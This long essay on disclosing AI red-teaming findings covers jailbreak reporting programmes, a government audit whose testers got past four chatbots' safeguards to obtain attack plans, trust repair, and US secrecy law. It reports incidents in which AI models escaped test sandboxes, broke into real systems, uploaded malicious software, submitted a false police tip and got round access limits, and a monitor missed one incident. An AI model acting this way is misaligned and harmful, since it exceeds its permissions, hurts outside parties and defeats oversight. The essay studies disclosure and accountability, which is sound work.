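Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Google, by contrast, has argued that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. The two sides may partly have different repairs in mind, since a company might stop one jailbreak within days and still have no defence against the next.

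Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both companies run reward programmes for jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and both require a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars researchers from disclosing even weaknesses the company has fixed, unless it consents. A researcher who joins therefore gives up the option to publish after a deadline, which is the main way coordinated disclosure puts pressure on companies.

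The agreements also make it unclear whether researchers may warn other companies. This is a serious problem because the same jailbreak can work on several companies' models. A company that fixes its own model and then publishes the attack may put the others' customers at risk, but if it says nothing, the others may not know they have anything to fix.

Companies also grade the severity of the reports they receive, often by criteria they keep private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives companies a reason to understate the results, because they like to advertise that their models withstood red-teaming. Both have first-hand experience but are not neutral. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. Barton-Cooper reported a serious jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

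Anthropic has a more open programme for jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The company introduced the programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains why this programme is more open than the one for weapons. That is plausible, but a company also has good reason to be more careful with instructions for making a biological weapon.

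They propose that confidentiality agreements continue to cover harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the company had repaired the weakness or a set period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected companies sooner. In the longer term, an independent clearinghouse would grade each report on a common scale and notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at once. It would set a deadline for repairs, help the researcher publish afterwards, and release statistics on how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

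CERT/CC has coordinated repairs and disclosure for ordinary software since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that FLARE-AI, the flaw-reporting tool described earlier, already sends reports into its process. A clearinghouse that did the same for dangerous jailbreaks would hold a collection of working attacks that criminals would want to steal, and each company it notified could leak them. Those risks are probably worth taking for a jailbreak that works on several models, because otherwise most of the affected companies would not be told.

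For a weakness with no full repair, the researcher could also use the 90-day deadline to announce only that the weakness exists, which products it affects and how serious it is, while withholding the attack itself. Customers could then decide whether to keep using the email assistant, and the company would face some pressure to limit the damage. But attackers would learn where to look even from a general announcement.

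### Leaving out the host's name

A report can also protect the company whose product was tested by leaving out its name, whether it describes one test in detail or pools the results of many. Other engineers learn more from a detailed account, but they may recognise the product from its features. Pooled results are harder to trace to a company but give less detail about how each weakness arose.

Under CBEST, a programme the Bank of England launched in 2014, banks and other important financial firms hire accredited companies to attack their live systems with the methods of criminals and hostile states. Regulators oversee the tests, see the results and follow the repairs. The Bank also publishes reports on weaknesses that recur across the tests, such as poor control of passwords and access, without naming the firms.

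Pooled reporting gives firms less reason to restrict a test for fear of bad publicity, and it lets untested firms look for the same problems. But customers can't find out how their own bank performed, so the scheme depends on regulators to make sure the bank fixes its weaknesses. A voluntary AI testing programme that published a pooled report would have no regulator to enforce repairs.

Anonymity is also harder to preserve in the AI industry because it has fewer companies. Suppose a pooled report says that one of four leading AI companies has a serious weakness. If the other three each announce that they are not the one, everybody will know which company it is.

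### Four chatbots and four letters

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Because the tests were covert, GAO did not have to negotiate what it could publish. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, names all four platforms. The report is dated 16 October and was released to the public on 18 November.

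All four platforms produced feasible attack plans, each in less than 12 hours. Two plans involved a bomb and two an attack on the electrical grid. Each platform's safeguards responded, for instance by refusing a request or suspending an account, but GAO got around them. The information in the plans was not new, although putting it together without AI could have taken weeks or months. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable.

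GAO named the platforms but reported their individual results under the letters A to D. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO assigned both the letters and the two scenarios at random. GAO described the suggested bomb targets as a hotel and a convention centre in major cities.

All four platforms failed, so readers of the letters can conclude that each named platform produced a usable plan. If one platform's safeguards had held, the same format would have left its maker under suspicion along with the others.

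Readers can't tell which platform produced which plan. If the letters were assigned to the four platforms at random, each platform has a 50 per cent chance of having produced a bomb plan.

Knowing which platform each letter stood for would be of limited help. GAO tested each platform on only one scenario, so the results don't show how a platform that produced a plan to attack the grid would have responded to questions about bombs. One successful attack also doesn't show how often such attacks work or how much skill they need, and GAO warned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. If GAO had named the platforms, newspapers could have reported that a particular chatbot had planned a bombing, even though GAO had chosen that chatbot's scenario at random.

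But identifying the platforms only by letter also makes it harder to hold any one company responsible. A business choosing between the four platforms can't look up how each one's safeguards failed, and an outsider who wants to retest a particular weakness doesn't know which platform to test. GAO could largely solve this without naming the companies publicly, by giving each company its own result and telling a regulator which letter stands for which company.

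The results were also about five months old or more when the public saw them. AI companies update their models often, so a reader in November could not tell from them whether the current versions would fail in the same way.

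## Whether reporting the repair restores trust

A company that discloses a weakness gives its customers a reason to leave. Reporting the repair may persuade some of them to stay, but announcing a repair is much easier than making one, and customers usually can't check the work. They may therefore trust a company that hasn't fixed the weakness, or leave one that has fixed it but explained the repair badly.

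### Being trusted and deserving it

In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people need to be able to tell whom to trust, and that more openness doesn't necessarily help them. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one expects the other party to behave well. A customer who leaves her mail with the email company trusts it in this sense. The company deserves her trust if it has fixed the leak and is likely to find and fix the next one.

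When a company is open about a weakness, it may do up to four separate things, each of which gives customers different information.

| What the company does | What customers can infer | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the weakness | The company knows about it and was willing to tell them | Whether it has done anything about it |
| Explains the cause | Whether the same mistake could have caused other weaknesses | Whether the explanation is right |
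| States the remedial action | What it claims to have changed, which someone could check later | Whether the change works |
| Lets someone else check | Whether the repair withstood that person's attacks | Whether a different attack would succeed |

An announcement is good evidence of a repair only if companies that haven't fixed the problem are much less likely to announce a repair than companies that have. Suppose customers think there is an even chance that the company has fixed the leak. If 90 per cent of companies with a working repair would announce it, but so would 80 per cent of those whose repair had failed, an announcement raises the chance of a working repair from 50 per cent to only 53. If an outside tester would pass 90 per cent of working repairs and 20 per cent of failed ones, a pass would raise the chance from 50 per cent to 82.

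### Apologies for mistakes and for dishonesty

The participants in Kim and colleagues' experiments played managers hiring an accountant. They watched a recorded interview in which the applicant was accused of filing an incorrect tax return in a previous job. Some heard that the applicant hadn't known the tax rules well enough (a failure of competence), and others that the applicant had broken them deliberately (a failure of integrity). The applicant then either apologised or denied responsibility.

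An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation concerned competence, but a denial worked better when it concerned integrity. Kim and colleagues explain this by how people interpret a single event. Even skilled people sometimes perform badly, so one mistake reveals little about someone's ability, and an apology adds a promise to do better. But people assume that an honest person never cheats, so admitting to one dishonest act seems to prove that someone is dishonest. Kurt Dirks, one of the researchers, said in WashU's *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that people give the dishonest act more weight than any later show of repentance.

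If this applies to companies, the email company should gain by apologising for never testing hidden text. It may gain much less by admitting that it knew about the leak and launched anyway, although customers need that information more.

The experiments measured whether participants trusted the applicant, not whether they were right to. In the second experiment, participants also learned whether the applicant was guilty. Applicants who turned out to be guilty did better if they had apologised, and innocent ones did better if they had denied it. A false denial can therefore backfire if the evidence comes out. But Fuoli et al. found that a company's denial can repair trust better than an apology even when the evidence is already strong. They contrast such results with the usual advice of crisis communication specialists, who regard an apology as the best way to restore a company's image.

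Declining to confirm or deny the accusation did not work well either. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) tested this reply in two further experiments, reported in *Silence Speaks Volumes*. Like an apology, it did not contest guilt, and like a denial, it did not promise improvement.

These experiments differ considerably from red-teaming. The participants had no history with the applicant and no repair to examine, and someone other than the applicant made the accusation. A host that publishes its own red team's finding can no longer deny it. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how customers will react to the cause of a weakness than to whether the host should publish it. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi cite slightly more relevant research, in which people considered an apology more sincere if it mentioned changes in procedure, though a company can sincerely adopt a procedure that doesn't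 work.

### Announcing bad news first

Researchers in crisis communication call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation reveals its own problem before anyone else does. In an experiment reported in *Stealing Thunder* (Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, 2005), people who read about a company's crisis found the company more credible if it had broken the news itself, and those who found it more credible thought the crisis less severe.

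In an earlier experiment, Arpan and Pompper's *Stormy Weather* (2003), journalists and journalism students also rated an organisation's spokespeople as more credible when the organisation came forward first. But they became more interested in the story too, and they didn't write about it more favourably. A small company whose leak nobody has noticed might reasonably worry about coming forward.

These studies support admitting a weakness early, at least when someone else is likely to reveal it. They compare who disclosed the weakness first and do not examine whether it had been repaired. Readers also could not tell whether the calmer impression they formed was accurate, so an organisation could use early admission to make a serious weakness seem minor.

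### Hospitals that admit their errors

Hospitals provide evidence from real disputes. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began investigating patient injuries, telling patients what it found, and offering compensation where its care was at fault. It continued to defend care it considered reasonable.

Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, examined 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007. After the disclosure programme was fully in place, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 to 0.95 years, and the health system's monthly liability costs fell by about 59 per cent.

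The study compared one organisation before and after a change, so it can't show that disclosure caused the fall. Malpractice claims were also declining elsewhere in Michigan towards the end of the period. And patients may have sued less because they had already been offered money, without trusting the hospital any more.

Later studies are encouraging but less dramatic. *The "Seven Pillars" Response to Patient Safety Incidents* (Lambert and colleagues, 2016) found that claims at the University of Illinois hospital in Chicago roughly halved after a similar programme began, while staff reports of incidents nearly doubled. As in Edmondson's study of drug errors, the rise in reports may reflect greater openness, not worse care. *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that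 had such a programme with others that didn't. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, most other measures didn't change significantly, and none of the four did worse.

An apology without the rest of the programme may backfire. Many American states have laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi found that these laws did not reduce malpractice claims overall, and that doctors who didn't perform surgery became more likely to be sued. One possible reason is that an apology alerts patients to errors they would otherwise have missed.

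The hospital programmes combined an admission, an explanation, money and often a change in practice. They dealt with people who had already come to harm, whereas a red team tries to find a weakness before anyone else does. The programmes are therefore a better model for a company that has to tell customers their mail has leaked than for one whose testers found the weakness in time. They do show, however, that a large organisation can routinely admit serious errors without provoking many lawsuits.

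### What investors make of a missing repair

Research on share prices is closer in subject to red-teaming because it deals with software flaws. Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, studied 147 announcements. They estimated how each company's shares would have moved that day given the rest of the market, and treated the difference between the estimated and actual movement as the effect of the announcement.

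The companies lost about 0.6 per cent of their value on average, or $60 million for a company worth $10 billion. The loss was larger when the company had no patch ready at the announcement and when the flaw was more serious.

This fits the idea that people react less badly to a weakness if they hear about the repair at the same time. But nobody assigned the patches at random. A company may lack one because the flaw is unusually hard to fix, or because an angry researcher published without warning, and either could worry investors by itself. Investors also care about future profits, which depend only partly on customers' safety. If customers had no other supplier, the share price might barely move however dangerous the flaw was.

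The study also concerns ordinary software, where a patch normally removes the flaw. When an AI company says it has "mitigated" prompt injection, investors can't assume the flaw is gone.

### When a repair can be used in court

A company's lawyers may object to announcing a repair because it sounds like admitting the product was defective. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence partly addresses that concern. If someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person can't use it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning. Without such a rule, companies might put off repairs until a lawsuit was over. A repair is also weak proof of fault, since a careful company may improve its product after an accident it could not have foreseen.

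The rule has several gaps. A court can admit the repair as evidence for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness, or showing that a precaution was feasible or that the company controlled the product, if the company disputes this. The rule limits only what a court may hear at trial, so the other side can still demand to see evidence of the repair beforehand. It doesn't bind regulators, journalists or customers, and state courts apply their own versions.

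The timing of the repair also matters. Suppose the assistant leaks one customer's mail in March, the red team reports the flaw in April, the company changes the product in May, and an attacker gets around the change in June. Only the June victim can use the May repair to prove that the company was at fault, because the company made it before that injury. The repair could help show that the company already knew about the weakness.

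The rule covers only the remedial measures described in a public notice. If the notice also admits that the weakness existed, the other side can normally use that admission as the company's own statement. Several federal appeals courts have also held that an investigation into an accident isn't itself a remedial measure, so a report on the cause may be admissible even when the repair isn't. Unless legal privilege applies, a company's lawyers therefore have more reason to object to a frank explanation than to a list of repairs. But it's hard to judge from a list of repairs alone whether the company fixed the right thing.

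### Two notices about the same test

Suppose two companies each receive 12 findings from a red team. One publishes only the sentence "All findings have been addressed," and the other publishes a table.

| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Repaired, and the repair passed a retest | 7 |
| Repaired but not retested | 3 |
| Accepted, with reasons | 2 |

The one-sentence notice could be true of either company. A host can address a finding by accepting the weakness, so a reader can't rule out either 12 working repairs or 12 accepted weaknesses. If each finding has one of the three statuses in the table, the notice fits all 91 possible sets of totals.

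A reader of the table knows that at least two weaknesses remain and that three more might. If one repair in five fails and a retest always catches the failures, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one of the three untested repairs has failed. On average, 2.6 of the 12 weaknesses would remain. Next year, the reader can ask whether the company has retested those three repairs and whether its reasons for accepting the other two weaknesses still hold.

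The table can still mislead, because it counts a cosmetic fault and a leak of private mail as one finding each, and the leak could be one of the two the company accepted. The company could also make its record look better by splitting an easy finding into four. It should give the red team's severity rating for each finding, and say who did the retest and whether they tried variations on the original attack. It can do this without publishing the attack. If naming an untested repair would direct attackers to it, the company could give customers the total straight away and the details after the retest.

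The more serious problem is that an honest table makes a company look worse. A hurried customer may prefer a company that says it has "addressed" every weakness to one that lists five it has not fixed. If only one company publishes a table, that company may lose business. A shared format would reduce this penalty, because customers could see that every company accepts some weaknesses and would question any company that left the column blank.

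GAO, the congressional auditor, already does something similar for US government agencies. Its website lists each recommendation and whether it is open, partially addressed, closed as implemented or closed as not implemented. GAO's staff decide when to close a recommendation, so an agency can't close one just by saying it has finished the work. In recent years agencies have implemented roughly three-quarters of GAO's recommendations within four years. A recommendation's status shows whether the agency did what GAO asked, which doesn't always solve the problem.

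Charnock and colleagues propose a reporting process for AI companies that admit embedded evaluators. The company would make a senior employee responsible for its response, publish a plan stating which recommendations it intended to adopt, and report its progress periodically. Evaluators with continuous access could check whether a repair still worked months later, which matters because a new version of a model can bring back an old weakness. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board or another oversight body.

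### Anthropic's reports from July to October 2026

AI laboratories have recently published detailed accounts of accidents during their own tests. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Although no red team had set out to demonstrate these weaknesses, the accidents raised the same questions about what to admit and when.

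*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In each case, the model was trying to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

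Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking. It identified the three incidents on 24 July, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Detection had been much slower, since the earliest incident dated from April.

Anthropic revised its explanation of the cause. In July it wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matched what their developers intended). On 9 September, after more analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them carry on. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude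 said.

It also withdrew some of the reassurance it had given. The July report noted that the most recent of the three models had stopped once it identified its target as real. When researchers reran that model from points in the same test, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

The September report added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic found it while collecting records for METR, the outside evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. Preparing for an outside review had therefore already exposed a gap in the company's own account.

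The corrections are some evidence of honesty, because Anthropic volunteered facts that made it look worse, though a reader could take them as a sign of carelessness. They also show that a quick explanation of a cause can be wrong even when the company is trying to be open. A host can deal with this by publishing the facts and its immediate precautions first, and labelling any explanation as provisional. Anthropic said in July that it would update its account if details changed, but it still drew "cautious optimism" from its early analysis.

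### Repairs in progress

A separate Anthropic report, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), describes the remedial action. Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them after adding safeguards, including a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. It asked outside partners to verify before each test that the environment was sealed, and to tell the model explicitly which targets were off limits. It also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

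The report is more like the table of 12 findings than the one-sentence notice. Anthropic stated that some training environments remained paused pending review or improvements to the monitor. It also admitted that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

In September Anthropic published something like a retest. In a simulation based on one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded the malicious package, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, which is a large improvement but not a complete repair. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the company was cautious about applying the results to the real world. It also found that one of its new monitors would have missed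 the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the incident as having no real consequences.

Anthropic ran these tests itself. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. An independent investigation like this would let outsiders rely on more than the company's word.

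### The police who heard in October

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed less serious behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and found ways around access restrictions. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It didn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) that the company also switched off live web access for its internal evaluations.

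According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police didn't know about the incident until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, two days before it published its report.

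The police then found the tip in their records and confirmed that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them. This supports Anthropic's judgement about the impact in this case, and the police had no reason to flatter the company. But *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the police complained they had not been told for months, and *The Business Times* quoted them as calling a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

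Eighty-one days passed between the tip and the call or message that informed the police about it. How badly this reflects on Anthropic depends on when it found the tip, which Fortune does not report. If the company found it in early October, its monitoring was slow, but if it found it in August, it left the police with a false lead that could have been removed. In the terms of the trust experiments, people would probably see slow monitoring as a failure of competence and a deliberate wait as a failure of integrity. A company that wants credit for prompt disclosure should therefore publish three dates for each incident: when it happened, when the company discovered it and when it told those affected.

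Anthropic could have told the police about the tip before it had finished classifying the other cases or drafting its report.

None of these accounts measures whether the disclosures changed anyone's trust in Anthropic. One police department's anger and praise from people who already favour openness don't show how the wider public reacted. In a 2024 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, 57 per cent of Americans said more transparency about how businesses use AI would reduce their concerns. But people's predictions about their own reactions are unreliable, and the question wasn't about companies that reveal their failures. A better study would randomly show people different notices about the same weakness, ask whether they would use the product, and test whether the notices helped them tell repaired products from unrepaired ones.

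### Disclosure instead of repair

Critics of voluntary disclosure can argue that it lets a company look responsible at little cost. Suppose a repair costs the company 3 and saves it only 2, because most of the harm falls on customers. Customers would reward a repair with extra business worth 2. If they can verify the repair, the company gains 1 by making it and nothing by pretending. If they can't verify it but trust the company's announcement, the company still gains 1 by making the repair but gains 2 by announcing one and doing nothing.

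An honest disclosure can make the person disclosing behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated further, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. The experiment involved conflicts of interest, not product flaws, but a company that has published a weakness might feel that customers now use the product at their own risk.

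Anthropic acted as well as disclosing. It reported pausing both tests and training, which delays work the company wants to finish. But Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) pointed out that although Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed or paused some work, neither was stopping. Whether they should have stopped depends on how dangerous the remaining weaknesses are, which a list of completed tasks can't establish.

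Disclosure can also lead to repairs elsewhere. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published an incident, and found break-ins that two of the victims hadn't noticed. That benefit didn't depend on whether anyone trusted OpenAI more afterwards.

The type of repair matters, as well as whether one was made. Switching off live web access should prevent Claude from submitting another false tip during an internal evaluation, but those evaluations can no longer test how Claude behaves on real websites, where customers will use it. A fall in reported incidents next year would therefore not by itself show that the models had improved.

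## What secrecy law keeps out of published findings

Anthropic could publish an account of its models' break-ins because the records belonged to the company. A government can make it illegal for people with access to its findings to disclose them. In a few fields, the law also restricts what private companies may publish about their own tests.

### Four conditions for a secret

The main American secrecy rules come from President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). They still applied in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), an announcement by the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system.

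An official can classify information only under four conditions. The official must have written authority to classify. The government must own, control or have produced the information, or someone else must have produced it for the government. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, weapons of mass destruction, and vulnerabilities of systems or installations "relating to the national security". The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that releasing the information could reasonably be expected to cause.

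Information is classified as Confidential if its release is expected to cause damage, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. Officials must not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need to. If an official can't set an earlier end date for the classification, they normally have to set it at ten years, but can choose up to 25.

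The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. The White House's 1982 order on classification had almost the same wording. The ban concerns the official's reasons, so an embarrassing finding can still be classified if its release would also damage national security. Many serious findings about a military system would be both embarrassing and damaging to national security if released, which makes the ban hard to enforce.

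Officials may also classify a combination of harmless facts if it reveals something that the separate facts don't. Suppose the public knows that an old version of the email assistant leaks mail, and that forty military offices use the assistant. A list of the offices that still have the old version might qualify as secret, because an attacker could use it to find the vulnerable offices.

Most documents are classified without a fresh assessment of the damage disclosure would do. Anyone who summarises classified material, or follows an official guide to what is secret, has to carry the existing markings into the new document, which is called derivative classification. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, by Lauren Harper, reports that in 2017, the last year with government-wide data, officials made 58,501 original classification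 decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or about 840 for each original. A red team that compares a model's answers with classified facts may therefore have to mark its report secret even if nobody has considered whether publishing the results would cause harm.

### The email flaw under three owners

Suppose three red teams each find that hidden text makes an email assistant forward private mail in 14 of 50 attempts. The first team works for the company that makes the assistant. The second is a contractor the Air Force hired to test it at a base. The third is made up of Commerce Department staff who test the commercial version.

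| Red team | Is it the government's information? | Is it in a permitted category? | Would release cause identifiable damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own | No | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Air Force contractor | Yes | Yes, if the base uses the assistant for military work | Probably, until someone repairs the flaw |
| Commerce Department | Yes | Doubtful | Hard to show |

The company's finding doesn't meet the ownership condition, so the government can't classify it, however dangerous it is. If the company sends a copy to an agency, officials can restrict what they write about it, but the company can still publish what it already knew unless it has agreed not to. One exception is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government order a private inventor to keep a patent application secret. Including classified facts from the government in its own report also doesn't give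 a company the right to publish them.

The contractor can't classify anything itself. If it believes the finding needs classification, it must protect the finding and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The Air Force might reasonably classify the exact attack and the name of the base while the flaw is open. After a repair and a successful retest, officials would find it harder to identify any damage from disclosure, and the order requires them to declassify information that no longer meets the conditions for classification.

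The Commerce Department's finding belongs to the government but concerns a product that anyone can buy. An official would have to explain how a leak of customers' mail relates to national security. That might be possible if government offices relied on the product, but possible embarrassment to the company or the department would not be enough.

### Nuclear secrets that nobody had to classify

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the ownership rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and on producing nuclear material or using it to generate energy, unless the government has removed the data from that category. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data, and no official has to decide that it is secret, so lawyers call it "born secret". Executive Order 13526 leaves Restricted Data to the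 Act, so the order's normal time limits don't apply.

The government tried to enforce this rule against a magazine in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a political monthly, planned to print his article. After the Department of Energy received a draft, the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication. It argued that even facts from public sources could be dangerous when combined.

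Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a country build one sooner. He feared that a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", while a mistaken ruling against the magazine would restrict its freedom to publish. In March he issued an injunction, which lasted about six months.

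In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed the article in its November issue. No appeals court ever decided whether the government can suppress nuclear information that a private citizen has worked out from public sources.

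A tester at an AI laboratory who gets a model to explain a weapon design may have produced Restricted Data without dealing with the government. She can't easily check whether she has, because the detailed guides to what is secret are restricted too. If she publishes the model's answer to show how serious the weakness is, she could face prosecution.

### What Anthropic and the nuclear agency could publish

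Anthropic avoided some of this difficulty by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, which Anthropic believed was the first use of a leading AI model in a top-secret environment. The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Firstpost reported that Anthropic did not disclose any findings at the time but planned to share results with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

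After a year of tests, NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how they did this without exchanging secrets. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic could not hand over customers' conversations, so it used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial conversations, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

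Anthropic reported that in this test the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the conversations about weapons, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all conversations correctly. Outsiders can infer that about 73 per cent of the test conversations concerned weapons, because the 3.8 per cent of wrong labels must all be weapons conversations that the classifier missed. If there were about 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless conversations would have about a one-in-five chance of raising no false alarms in a sample that small. Anthropic did find false alarms in real use, when news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons.

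However, the published figures describe the safeguard, not the weakness that made it necessary. Anthropic's account doesn't include what NNSA's testers got Claude to explain, how often they succeeded, or whether later models did better. Some of those answers might help a weapons programme. Saying only whether the tests found a serious weakness would be less dangerous, but a hostile state could still learn from it whether Claude was worth trying.

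The partnership has also faced political trouble. In March 2026, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

CAISI can also test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified settings under agreements announced in May 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. By then, the taskforce CAISI leads for joint national-security testing had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, asks developers to share some new models with the government before other partners get them. Testing a model in a secure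 room doesn't make every result secret, but if the testers use a classified answer key, publishing which answers the model got right could reveal the key.

### Restrictions short of classification

Officials and companies can keep a finding private without classifying it. The label "sensitive security information" covers material whose release would harm transport security, including many vulnerability assessments and test results. Its restrictions bind airlines, airports and their contractors as well as officials. Congress has forbidden using the label to hide errors or prevent embarrassment, much as Executive Order 13526 does for classified information.

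A similar category, "safeguards information", covers the detailed security arrangements of nuclear plants. Its restrictions apply to the private companies that own the plants, even when their own staff wrote the document, and people who disclose the information without permission can face civil or criminal penalties.

How information is labelled can affect whether the law protects a whistleblower who discloses it. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) planned to remove marshals from some long flights to save money. TSA later dismissed him for revealing sensitive security information. Federal whistleblower law doesn't protect public disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law", but the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that TSA's own regulations did not count as law for this purpose. MacLean would have had no such defence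 if the information had been properly classified.

Export controls restrict who may receive certain technical information. A company can usually publish unclassified commercial technology without a licence, but may need one to send the same details privately to a foreign colleague, even one working in the United States. The controls on hacking tools exempt information shared to report or fix a vulnerability, so they rarely prevent coordinated disclosure. The rules for military technology are stricter.

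Contracts can restrict much more than any of these laws. Defense Department contracts often forbid a company to release even unclassified information about its work without written approval. In the earlier example, the Air Force could decide not to classify the contractor's finding and still refuse to let the contractor publish it.

### What a records request can obtain

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a US federal agency for its records. It doesn't cover records that only a company holds, so a newspaper could request the Commerce Department's report on the email assistant but not the company's own.

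One of the Act's nine exemptions covers material that is "in fact properly classified", as quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*. A judge can examine the document privately, but courts usually defer to officials on the damage its release would likely cause. An agency can classify a finding after someone requests it, as long as a senior official directs or takes part in a review of that particular document.

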